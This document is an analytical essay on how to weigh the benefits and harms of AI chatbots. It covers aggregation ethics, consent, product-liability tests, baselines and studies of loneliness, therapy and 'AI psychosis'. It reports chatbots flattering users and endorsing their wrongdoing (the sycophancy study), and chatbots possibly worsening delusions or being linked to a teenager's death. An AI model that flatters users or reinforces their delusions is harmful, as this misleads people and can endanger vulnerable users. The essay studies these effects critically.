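$$\mathbf{U} = \mathbf{C}_{\text{after}} - \mathbf{C}_{\text{before}}, \qquad \mathbf{C} = (I_1, I_2, \dots, I_K)$$

Each *I* is one measurable ability, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember without help. The assessor calculates a separate list for each group of users, each goal and each setting, and repeats the measurement over time.

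They illustrate this with an invented company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports a benchmark score of 89% and says engineers finish tasks 32% faster, so under the standard evaluation the company would roll it out. Separate measurements give a score of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors, whose skills decline, and −0.5 for security review. If the security score is left out, the average across engineers is positive whenever more than about 43% of them are senior. But the company couldn't tell from the average that the obvious solution is to give the assistant only to senior engineers.

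Mondal and Bhardwaj write that "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". Yet the +0.4 for senior engineers is already a weighted sum of several indicators, so the example avoids adding only across groups. Mondal and Bhardwaj also accept that deciding whether to deploy requires ranking the options, and they allow a weighted total for that purpose.

An assessor doesn't need weights if a new model is better than the old one on every indicator for every group, because no choice of weights could reverse the result. This becomes less likely as indicators and groups are added. Five groups and four indicators give 20 comparisons, and if each were independent and equally likely to go either way, the new model would win all of them about once in a million times. In most cases someone has to decide how much a loss on one indicator matters compared with a gain on another. Reporting the indicators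 separately at least lets the public see the gains and losses that person had to weigh.

### Where the experts disagreed

*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) examines what responsible design means for chatbots that people use for emotional support without a clinician. The researchers interviewed 24 experts, each with at least five years' experience: 11 in health technology and design, seven in ethics and policy, and six in clinical work or research. After the first 18 interviews, they read more than 100 US policy documents on products and services such as over-the-counter drugs, nutritional supplements and primary care. They then took their draft findings to the six clinical experts and some of the original interviewees.

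The experts agreed that a tool's risks should be proportionate to the benefits it guarantees. A tool that promises only a general lift in mood, like a nutritional supplement, should carry almost no risk, while one that treats a specific condition may carry more.

The agreement did not extend to a hypothetical tool that improves the mental health of many users and endangers the lives of a few. Most participants with backgrounds in medicine, health policy and health technology would accept it if users knew the risk, as they would accept a breakthrough drug. A psychiatric nurse gave the example of lamotrigine, a medicine for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Another participant thought that reluctance to accept such risks had held back mental health care, whereas cancer doctors routinely accept them.

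The experts with strong reservations came mainly from ethics and human-centred design. One mentioned the teenager whose family blames a Character.AI chatbot for his death, and asked whether anyone could do better than a standard under which one such death can be acceptable because most users are fine. Two participants doubted that "commensurate" was a high enough standard, but couldn't say what should replace it.

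These interviews show that informed people disagree, roughly along professional lines, but they don't show how common each opinion is. Cooper and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and then referrals, and they deliberately left out patients and users, who would bear the risk. The lamotrigine example is also easier than the question they asked. A patient who takes lamotrigine accepts a small danger for a treatment that may help them, whereas the hard question is whether one person's benefit can justify harm to someone else.

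### One person's loss and other people's gains

People often accept pain now for a benefit later, as when they go to the dentist. The trade makes sense because the same person suffers and gains. When the benefit goes to someone else, the person who suffered is not compensated. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and it is the main argument against adding benefits across people.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known example. Equipment has fallen on Jones, who works in the transmitter room of a television station, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they wait an hour until the match ends, his injury won't get worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

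Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person may object only on their own behalf. If sparing Jones an hour of agony means that a million viewers miss fifteen minutes of football, each viewer can object only to their own missed fifteen minutes, and they cannot combine their objections into a bigger one.

A tally automatically adds the viewers' losses together. Suppose Jones's wellbeing falls by ten points on a ten-point scale for the hour, and each viewer's falls by one point for a quarter of an hour. Jones loses ten point-hours and each viewer loses a quarter of one, so with more than 40 viewers, leaving him there gives the better total.

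Refusing ever to add has its own problems. It would mean saving one person from death rather than any number from paraplegia. Alex Voorhoeve proposed a middle position in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and defended it in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). People's claims to help are stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A decision-maker should add up claims, but only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest one competing with them:

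$$T = \sum_{k \,:\; s_k \,\geq\, r(s_{\max})} n_k \, s_k$$

Here *s* is the strength of each person's claim in group *k*, *n* is the number of people in the group, and *r* is a threshold that depends on the strongest claim, *s*ₘₐₓ. Claims below the threshold do not count, however many there are.

Voorhoeve sets the threshold by asking when a decent person could put their own need ahead of a stranger's. Someone with one dose of medicine may use it to prevent their own paraplegia, even if a stranger will die without it, but may not use it to prevent their own headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

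Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people about these two cases. The last column of the table shows which measures of an AI system's effects would give the same pair of answers.

| Can enough cases outweigh one young adult's life? | Share of answers | Measures that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia yes, headaches no | 63.9% | None |
| Neither | 31.2% | Mortality count |
| Both | 4.1% | QALYs, DALYs and WELLBYs |
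| Headaches yes, paraplegia no | 0.8% | None |

Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve thinks people interested in the question were probably overrepresented. Even so, fewer than one in 20 gave the answers that every health-adjusted or wellbeing total implies. Public reaction in Oregon provides some further evidence. In 1990 officials there ranked treatments for Medicaid, which covers poor residents, by cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged that capping teeth came ahead of treating fatal appendicitis.

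Voorhoeve's principle would probably rule out counting the invented health chatbot's 10 million small gains, because a decent person would hardly insist on feeling slightly better for three months if it meant two years of poorer health for a stranger. But Voorhoeve's argument covers only natural harms and decisions whose results are certain, whereas a developer rarely knows who will suffer and may itself have caused the harm.

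The principle also has the odd consequence that adding a third option can change the choice between the first two. Suppose that sparing a billion people the loss of a finger matters more than sparing a thousand people paraplegia, but that no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death. A decision-maker choosing between the first two should save the fingers. If saving one person's life becomes a third option, the fingers no longer count, and the decision-maker should prevent the paraplegia rather than save the fingers or the life. Voorhoeve defends this by comparing it to a promise, which can rule out one option even for someone who ends up justifiably breaking it. For AI, the choice between two versions of a chatbot could depend on a third version that nobody intends to release.

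### Small risks for small benefits

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) argues that people who refuse to weigh headaches against a death are inconsistent. Norcross reasons that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and enough severe mutilations are worse than one death. If enough cases of each harm can outweigh one case of the next more severe harm, and "worse than" is transitive, then some finite number of headaches is worse than a death. To avoid this conclusion, someone must either find a step where no number of lesser harms outweighs the greater one or accept that "worse than" is not transitive. Voorhoeve's principle gives up transitivity, which is why a third option can reverse its ranking of the other two.

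Norcross then turns to speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Most people do not think the government is obliged to impose one, so they already accept deaths in return for small benefits to a large number of people.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same result through probabilities. One person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. But it seems better for those five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day, since most people would accept the small risk of a fatal crash to drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

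Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, presses a similar point against Scanlon's theory. Nearly everything people do imposes some risk on others, so a principle that never let small benefits to many justify a risk of serious harm to one would forbid all action, according to Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*

If that is right, refusing to add up harms and benefits only hides the exchange rate between them. Suppose a safety check would delay 200 million harmless conversations by five seconds each and prevent one death. The delays add up to about 32 years of waiting. In deciding whether to install the check, a company judges whether that waiting is worse than the death, even if it never does the sum. Someone who refuses on principle to trade seconds against lives would have to install every such check, and the delays would eventually make the product unusable.

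However, the speed limit is a weaker analogy than it looks. Most people who face the extra danger also get the quicker journeys, and many would accept that exchange for themselves. If every user of a product gains more than they risk, a developer can justify the product to each of them separately, without counting anyone else's benefits. This argument works only if the risk is spread fairly evenly, and for chatbots it probably isn't.

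### Consent, age and vulnerability

Suppose a companion app has a million users and causes one death a year. If the risk is spread evenly, each user's chance of dying from it is one in a million, about the same as from driving 80 miles in the United States. Many adults would accept that risk for a year of company. But if the risk falls entirely on 1,000 teenagers in distress, each of them has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. That is as high as the risk of the serious skin reaction that lamotrigine can cause, which most patients survive. The total is one death a year in both cases, but only the first distribution of risk could be justified to every user.

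Consent can make a risk acceptable that would otherwise be wrong to impose. Most of the experts Cooper and colleagues interviewed held adult users responsible for their own choices as long as the makers had informed them honestly, though others had reservations. The nurse can tell a patient that the chance of a reaction is about one in 1,000, but no chatbot company can yet give its users a comparable figure for suicide or delusions, because nobody knows it. One expert also doubted that labels change behaviour, since people eat biscuits and crisps with the nutrition label in front of them.

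Norcross argues that consent doesn't explain why the public tolerates higher speed limits, because some of the people killed never consented. They include children who didn't choose to travel and people who never use a car but die from traffic fumes. Nor did voters clearly consent, since only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections and speed limits weren't a campaign issue. Norcross takes this as a reason to accept trading lives for convenience without consent. One could equally conclude that policies that put children at risk need a stronger justification than convenience.

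A company can at least act on age. The FDA can limit a drug's approval to a group defined by age or severity of illness when the benefits outweigh the risks for that group but not for everyone. The agency is also likely to tolerate less risk when users are healthy or have safer options, which would describe most teenagers who use a companion chatbot for fun.

Vulnerability is harder, because the people most at risk may also have the most to gain. A rule that kept distressed people away from therapy apps would have excluded the women in the Mindsurf trial, who were better off with the app. *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), a commentary by three senior psychiatrists, argues that a chatbot that validates its users can help people with milder problems but can be extremely dangerous for those with severe ones. It also criticises AI companies for releasing chatbots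 without screening or warnings for the patients most at risk.

Screening is possible, at least for a product with a narrow purpose. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Alison Darcy describes Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that Darcy's company built. Any screening to exclude unsuitable people took place before they could use it, and the chatbot repeatedly reminded users that it was a robot and not a crisis service. More than 1.5 million people used Woebot, and the company detected no serious adverse events. Darcy adds that this kind of safety monitoring is expensive and slow enough to tempt other developers to avoid regulation altogether. Screening is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, since the same user may ask for a recipe one day and be in crisis a few days later.

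### The safer alternative

US product-liability law deals with a similar problem whenever someone sues over a dangerous design. Under the risk-utility test, which many states use, a court doesn't ask whether the product has done more good than harm. It asks whether the maker could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted this version of the test in its 1998 restatement of product-liability law, with exceptions for some products. In its simplest form, a design *d* is defective if there is an alternative *a* for which

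$$H_d - H_a > (U_d - U_a) + (C_a - C_d)$$

where *H* is the expected harm, *U* is the product's usefulness and *C* is its cost. The left side is the harm that the alternative would avoid. The right side is what the alternative would sacrifice in usefulness and extra cost.

Suppose a companion chatbot does 1,000 units of good and 50 of harm. A version that drops the romantic roleplay when a user shows signs of crisis would cost the same, do 990 units of good and cause 10 of harm. The original leaves people 950 units better off than no chatbot would, so a tally would favour releasing it. But it is defective under the risk-utility test, because the company could have avoided 40 units of harm by giving up only 10 of good.

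Courts that use the test still add benefits across people. If the safer version did only 900 units of good, the original would pass, because avoiding 40 units of harm would mean losing 100 units of good. The test wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that no amount of pleasant conversation can make up for a death. But it stops a company from defending an avoidable harm with the value of the whole product, since users would have had nearly all of that value from the safer version.

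Under the 1998 restatement, a maker that can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design should do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. For chatbots, this would shift some of the burden from users who clicked past a notice to the company that chose the design. The person suing usually has to show that a better design was available, which can be difficult with a drug or a car. This may be easier with an AI system, because developers often test several versions of a model, with stricter and looser safeguards, before choosing one to release.

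## Compared with what? The problem of the baseline

The risk-utility test compares a product with a safer version of the same product. But whether a product does people any good depends on the baseline, meaning what they would otherwise do, such as ring a friend, search the web, see a doctor or lie awake worrying. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin argues that chatbot use therefore has no fixed effect, and can be good for people compared with one alternative but bad for them compared with another. He draws a parallel with medicine, where the same drug can look helpful compared with a placebo but useless or even harmful compared with the treatment patients already get.

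The choice of baseline also matters for effects unrelated to health. In experiments that Tappin describes, people who researched crime rates or vaccine safety with early versions of ChatGPT ended up better informed than people who did no research, but no better informed than people who searched the web. Results were mixed when chatbot users were compared with people who read material written by experts.

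### How a total changes sign

Suppose 1,000 people with early symptoms of a stroke describe them to a chatbot, and 700 then go straight to hospital. Without the chatbot, perhaps only 500 would have gone if they had waited to see how they felt, and perhaps 900 if they had phoned a medical advice line. The chatbot therefore sends either 200 more people to hospital or 200 fewer, depending on which alternative it is compared with. If prompt treatment saves one life in 20, and each life saved is worth 10 QALYs, the chatbot has either prevented ten deaths and gained 100 QALYs or caused ten deaths and lost 100 QALYs. Switching to DALYs or WELLBYs would not settle whether it helps or harms, because each unit multiplies the same difference of 200 people by a different positive number.

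In reality, a product replaces several things at once. Its net effect is the average of its effects against each alternative, weighted by how often it replaces that alternative:

$$\text{net effect} = \sum_a s_a \,(Y_{\text{AI}} - Y_a)$$

Here *s* is the share of use that replaces alternative *a*, and *Y* is the outcome with the AI system or with the alternative. The shares add up to 1.

A hypothetical companion chatbot leaves its users' life satisfaction 0.3 points higher than if they had been alone, the same as if they had chatted to a stranger online, and 0.2 points lower than if they had been with a friend.

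| What the chatbot replaces | Effect of replacing it | Share among isolated users | Share among sociable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being alone | +0.3 | 50% | 20% |
| An online stranger | 0 | 30% | 20% |
| A friend | −0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| **Net effect** | | **+0.11** | **−0.06** |

Over a year with a million users, the first group would gain 110,000 WELLBYs and the second would lose 60,000. The total is positive only if the chatbot replaces fewer than three hours with friends for every two hours alone. Improving the chatbot by 0.05 points relative to every alternative would still leave the sociable users slightly worse off, so finding out who uses it could do more good than improving it.

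People who would otherwise have seen a friend are probably different from people who would otherwise have been alone, so each comparison in the formula has to be made among the people who would actually have had that alternative. The alternatives also change as AI spreads. Tappin suggests that the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot too. A study of one person's use would then compare the chatbot with an evening alone and count a benefit, even if both friends would have been better off in a world without chatbots.

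### Flattery, compared with whom?

Tappin's main example is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. It reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The humans were mostly Reddit commenters and professional advice columnists. For one set of questions, the researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases and the humans in 0%, but the human figure is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. They got similar results with paid online raters, who are also strangers to the person asking.

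People with a problem at home are more likely to talk to a spouse or a friend than to write to a columnist. That person usually hears one side of the story and has reasons to be kind. The study did not measure how often friends endorse each other's behaviour. If they do so more often than chatbots do, even a flattering chatbot is more critical than a friend.

The paper also reports experiments on how flattery affects people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a version instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and half got one instructed to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterwards, the first group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the second group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

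These results show that the two versions have different effects, but not which version caused the difference. The flattering one may have made people surer of themselves, the critical one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The average ratings, calculated from the published percentages, were about 5.2 with the flattering version and 4.2 with the critical one. If a sympathetic friend would have left the same people at 5.5, the flattering chatbot made them slightly less self-righteous than the friend would have.

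Another of the experiments supports Tappin's point. The researchers gave participants identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Flattery changed participants' judgment about as much in both cases. So if friends offer the same reassurance as a chatbot, they probably do about as much harm, and replacing one with the other changes little.

It is also unclear how much of the change was harmful. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, so an apology was not the better outcome for them.

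The study is still useful because it compares two versions of a model, as a developer must when deciding how agreeable its next model should be, although no company would release a chatbot that condemns everyone who asks it for advice. But the study cannot show whether people who confide in today's chatbots are worse off than if they had confided in someone else.

Courts may have to decide which baseline to use. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its official guidelines explain what "otherwise" means. It could mean no AI at all, a different version of the same AI, or the advice of the user's friends.

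### Therabot and the waiting list

Mental health experts helped train Therabot, a chatbot for treating depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it in the first large trial of generative AI therapy to attract wide attention. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes the trial in detail. The researchers recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms and gave 106 of them access to Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks. The other 104 went on a waiting list. The figures below are average changes on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where lower is better.

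| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

Without a comparison group, Therabot would have appeared to produce an improvement of more than six points, although people on the waiting list also improved by 2.6 points.

A waiting list is an unusual baseline. Tappin cites research suggesting that being on one can make symptoms worse, because knowing that help exists and not getting it is stressful. People who expect treatment next month may also put off looking for it elsewhere. If people who had never heard of Therabot would have improved by four points over the same period, its benefit falls from 3.5 points to about 2.1. If they would have seen a therapist and improved by seven points, Therabot leaves them 0.9 points worse off. Tappin points out that the university's press release encouraged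 comparisons with human therapy, which the trial did not test.

For some people, though, waiting is the real alternative. The Mental Elf quotes the head of an English mental health trust as saying that waits for psychological therapy now exceed a year. Based on this trial, a health service could reasonably offer Therabot to people in that queue but refuse to use it in place of therapists. It would also need to supervise Therabot as the trial's staff did. They checked its replies after it sent them and had to step in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

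### Loneliness against several alternatives

The problem is clearest in experiments that compare the same chatbot with several alternatives. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built on GPT-3, texting with a stranger, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. They measured loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

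| What people did for 15 minutes | Change in loneliness | Chatbot's effect compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to the chatbot | −7 | – |
| Texted with a stranger | −7 | 0 |
| Watched YouTube | −3 (not statistically significant) | −4 |
| Sat with their thoughts | +5 | −12 |

The chatbot's benefit is 12, 4 or 0 points, depending on which row of the table it is compared with. The table leaves out friends and family, whom many people would most like to talk to.

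The exact numbers may be unreliable, partly because the researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits, most of them for misunderstanding a confusing question. They report that the results held when they kept those people in, but Tappin warns that excluding people because of answers they gave after the experiment can bias the results. The groups also started at different levels of loneliness, from 32 for the YouTube group to 41 for the group that sat alone.

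In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. UX Tigers, a website about user experience, notes that loneliness fell by 10 points even in the comparison group, perhaps because filling in a daily questionnaire made people feel that someone cared. That left about seven points attributable to the chatbot.

Studies with more demanding comparisons have found less benefit from chatbots. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot had done better than a journaling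 exercise, so results can differ between populations even when the baseline is the same.

The largest trial used ordinary life as its baseline. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that many of the 12,365 participants enjoyed the conversations. But those who had them became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

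For a WELLBY total, this is better evidence than the 15-minute experiments, because the researchers asked about life satisfaction and the chatbot use replaced whatever participants would otherwise have done. But it measures the effect of telling people to confide in a chatbot. People who choose to do so may have fewer friends to neglect, which would make the effect less harmful, or may already be drifting away from the friends they have.

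### Rare harms: how many cases would have happened anyway?

A trial with 12,000 people is too small to study harms that affect one person in 10,000. The best-known example is "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that appear or get worse during long conversations with a chatbot. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, made one of the first estimates of how common it is, in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis*.

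Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers without telling them the subject beforehand. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He assumed this covered about 150 people per reader, or 623,400 in all. Readers reported 77 cases, or about one in 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for roughly a year, Alexander rounded this to one person in 10,000 a year.

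To test the method, he also asked readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. Their answers gave estimates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true figures of about 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good evidence that the readers could count the people they knew, but weaker evidence that they could recognise psychosis, and it does not show that they could tell whether a chatbot had caused it.

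Alexander then sorted the 60 cases that had clear enough descriptions and looked relevant:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and developed odd ideas but not psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and became psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group, a tenth of the total, fits the strict definition, so the strict rate is one person in 100,000 a year. That rate is based on six people, and by chance there could easily have been three or ten. Alexander acknowledges that his readers are unusual, that friends miss some cases, and that he was only trying to find the right order of magnitude. Both rates cover everyone close to the readers, including people who never use chatbots, so the rate among users is probably higher.

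The two estimates rest on extreme assumptions about the baseline. The looser one assumes the chatbot caused every case, and the stricter one assumes it caused none where the person already had a risk factor. The stricter assumption misses real harm, such as when a chatbot tips someone with bipolar disorder into a manic episode. Suppose chatbots made the difference in a quarter of the cases with an existing illness, half of those with another risk factor and 80% of the six. Leaving out the 16 people who were only eccentric, that is about 19 cases out of 60, or roughly one person in 30,000 a year. The plausible range is so wide because the true probabilities are unknown.

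Like suicide, psychosis is common enough that many chatbot users will develop it by coincidence. About 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so some 300,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would do so even if ChatGPT had no effect. At Alexander's strict rate, chatbots would add about 12,000 cases.

### What the Danish records contain

Medical records avoid the problem of amateur diagnosis because clinicians write them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. Of more than 10 million notes, 181 notes about 126 patients mentioned a chatbot or ChatGPT, including common misspellings. The researchers judged the notes on 38 patients to be compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the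 most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

They also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or for company, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

Dividing 38 by 53,974 does not give a valid estimate of risk. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes must miss most of the patients who used them, including some whom they harmed. Also, some of the 38 would have become ill anyway. A man who is developing paranoid ideas may spend his nights asking a chatbot about them, and his psychiatrist would write the same note whether or not the chatbot had made the delusion worse. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without chatbots.

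Østergaard goes further in *New research*, a press release from Aarhus University, where he describes the cases as the tip of the iceberg and argues that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia. That may be sensible advice, since a psychiatrist can urge caution before anyone has proved a cause. The release also reports that mentions of potential harm have become more frequent, but so many more people now use chatbots that mentions would have increased even if chatbots had become safer.

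Others have read the study as proof of harm. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, treats the Danish records as evidence that harm has already occurred. According to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, reports of this kind can suggest how chatbots might worsen delusions but cannot establish that they do. A tally of harms taken from the monitor would have a baseline of zero psychosis, although psychosis occurs in every population.

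### Paying people to stop

Researchers can find out what AI replaces by having people stop using it and seeing what they do instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. They paid half to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other half to stop for one day, at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

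People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also dealt with more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although people could use AI again. Because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, Zhao and colleagues suggest that even practical use may crowd out contact with other people. But the extension blocked every kind of use, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of practical use from that of companionship.

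The participants' accounts give a rough idea of the shares in the formula. In 7.7% of written responses, people mentioned asking a friend, relative or colleague something they would otherwise have asked AI. In 18.8%, they mentioned seeking more contact with others, and in 9.2%, having more free time or fewer distractions. Daily surveys found no significant change in working hours.

The study found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing, but its 625 participants were too few to rule out a small one. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) describes much larger experiments in which giving up Facebook improved emotional wellbeing by only 0.060 standard deviations and giving up Instagram by 0.041.

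The study has other limitations. Anyone who valued AI at more than $40 a week could not take part, so it may have missed the people who benefit most. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants' friends still had their chatbots, so the experiment measures what happens when one person stops, not when everyone does.

### Rollouts, outages and linked records

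Better data on how people spend their time would help estimate the shares. Tappin recommends methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and short surveys at random moments. Records of online activity can show that people visit fewer websites when a search engine gives them an AI summary, but not that they have stopped phoning a relative.

Developers could learn more from their own launches. If a company gives a feature to some users early and the rest later, the late group supplies a baseline:

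$$\text{effect} = \left(Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{early}} - Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{early}}\right) - \left(Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{late}} - Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{late}}\right)$$

If loneliness falls by three points in the early group and by two in the late group over the same months, the feature accounts for one point of the drop, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Choosing the early users at random makes that assumption safe.

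Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to people who adopted the companion chatbot Replika at different times. They compared the Reddit posts of 3,451 users in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum with those of similar people who used voice assistants or neither technology. Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, but also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. However, some people download a companion app just after a divorce or a death, and matching them with others on their earlier posts cannot remove the effect of an event that happens at the same time as the download. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports a similar difficulty in a 12-month study of adults in four countries,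 where loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots and chatbot use seemed to lead to loneliness.

A sudden loss of access avoids this problem, because the date of an outage is unrelated to events in any one user's life. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the Italian data protection authority. Few people relied on it then, but a similar interruption now would let researchers compare calls to crisis lines or visits to emergency departments with those in neighbouring countries. This would measure the effect of losing a chatbot, which may differ from the effect of never having had one.

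To learn whether a chatbot feature contributes to psychosis, researchers would need to link its rollout to health records. If a company launched the feature in randomly chosen places first, researchers could use national registers to check whether more people there were later diagnosed than elsewhere. Linking records to each person's chatbot use would not be enough, because sleeplessness and long nights online can be early symptoms of an episode as well as causes.

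A study of manageable size could detect a large effect. If chatbots added 10 cases of psychosis to the usual 25 per 100,000 people a year, a study with about 470,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase within a year. If they added only one, in line with Alexander's strict estimate, the study would need about 40 million people in each group. Few countries have that many people, let alone that many chatbot users, so investigators would still have to judge cases of such rare harms one at a time.

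## How much a death weighs against small everyday effects

Even if a company knew exactly what its chatbot had caused and prevented, it would still have to decide how many slightly happier or unhappier users matter as much as one death. Every outcome measure implies an answer, and applying all of them to the same facts makes the answers easy to compare.

### One invented deployment, five totals

In a hypothetical deployment, ten million people use a chatbot for a year. The chatbot causes 30 deaths among people who would each have lived another 50 years, and prevents 40 deaths among people who then each live another 10 years. It lifts 20,000 people out of mild depression for six months. It also lowers the life satisfaction of 200,000 heavy users by 0.1 points for the year, too little to change their answers on a health questionnaire. It has no effect on anyone else.

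The totals need a few more assumptions. The lost years would have had a health weight of 0.9, and the gained years have a weight of 0.7 because the people saved are older. Relief from mild depression adds 0.15 to a person's health weight and one point to their life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is 7 in both the lost and the gained years, and the neutral point is 0 for now.

DALYs also need a life table, which gives the years a person loses by dying at each age. According to Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, the Global Burden of Disease study now uses the longest life expectancy recorded in any country at each age. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, applies the table from the study's 2019 round, in which a death at 20 counts as about 69 lost years and a death at 80 as about 13. If the people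 who died were about 30 and those who survived were about 80, the table gives roughly 59 and 13 years instead of 50 and 10. The Global Burden of Disease study's weight for mild depression is 0.145.

| Effect | Lives | Life-years | QALYs | DALYs averted | WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths caused | −30 | −1,500 | −1,350 | −1,770 | −10,500 |
| 40 deaths prevented | +40 | +400 | +280 | +520 | +2,800 |
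| 20,000 people relieved of depression | 0 | 0 | +1,500 | +1,450 | +10,000 |
| 200,000 heavy users less satisfied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20,000 |
| **Total** | **+10** | **−1,100** | **+430** | **+200** | **−17,700** |

The chatbot saves a net ten lives but causes a net loss of 1,100 years of life. It improves health slightly on both health scales, but it makes people's lives worse by their own account. The numbers were chosen so that the measures would give conflicting results. If the ages were swapped, with the 40 people saved about 30 years old and the 30 who died about 80, all five totals would be positive.

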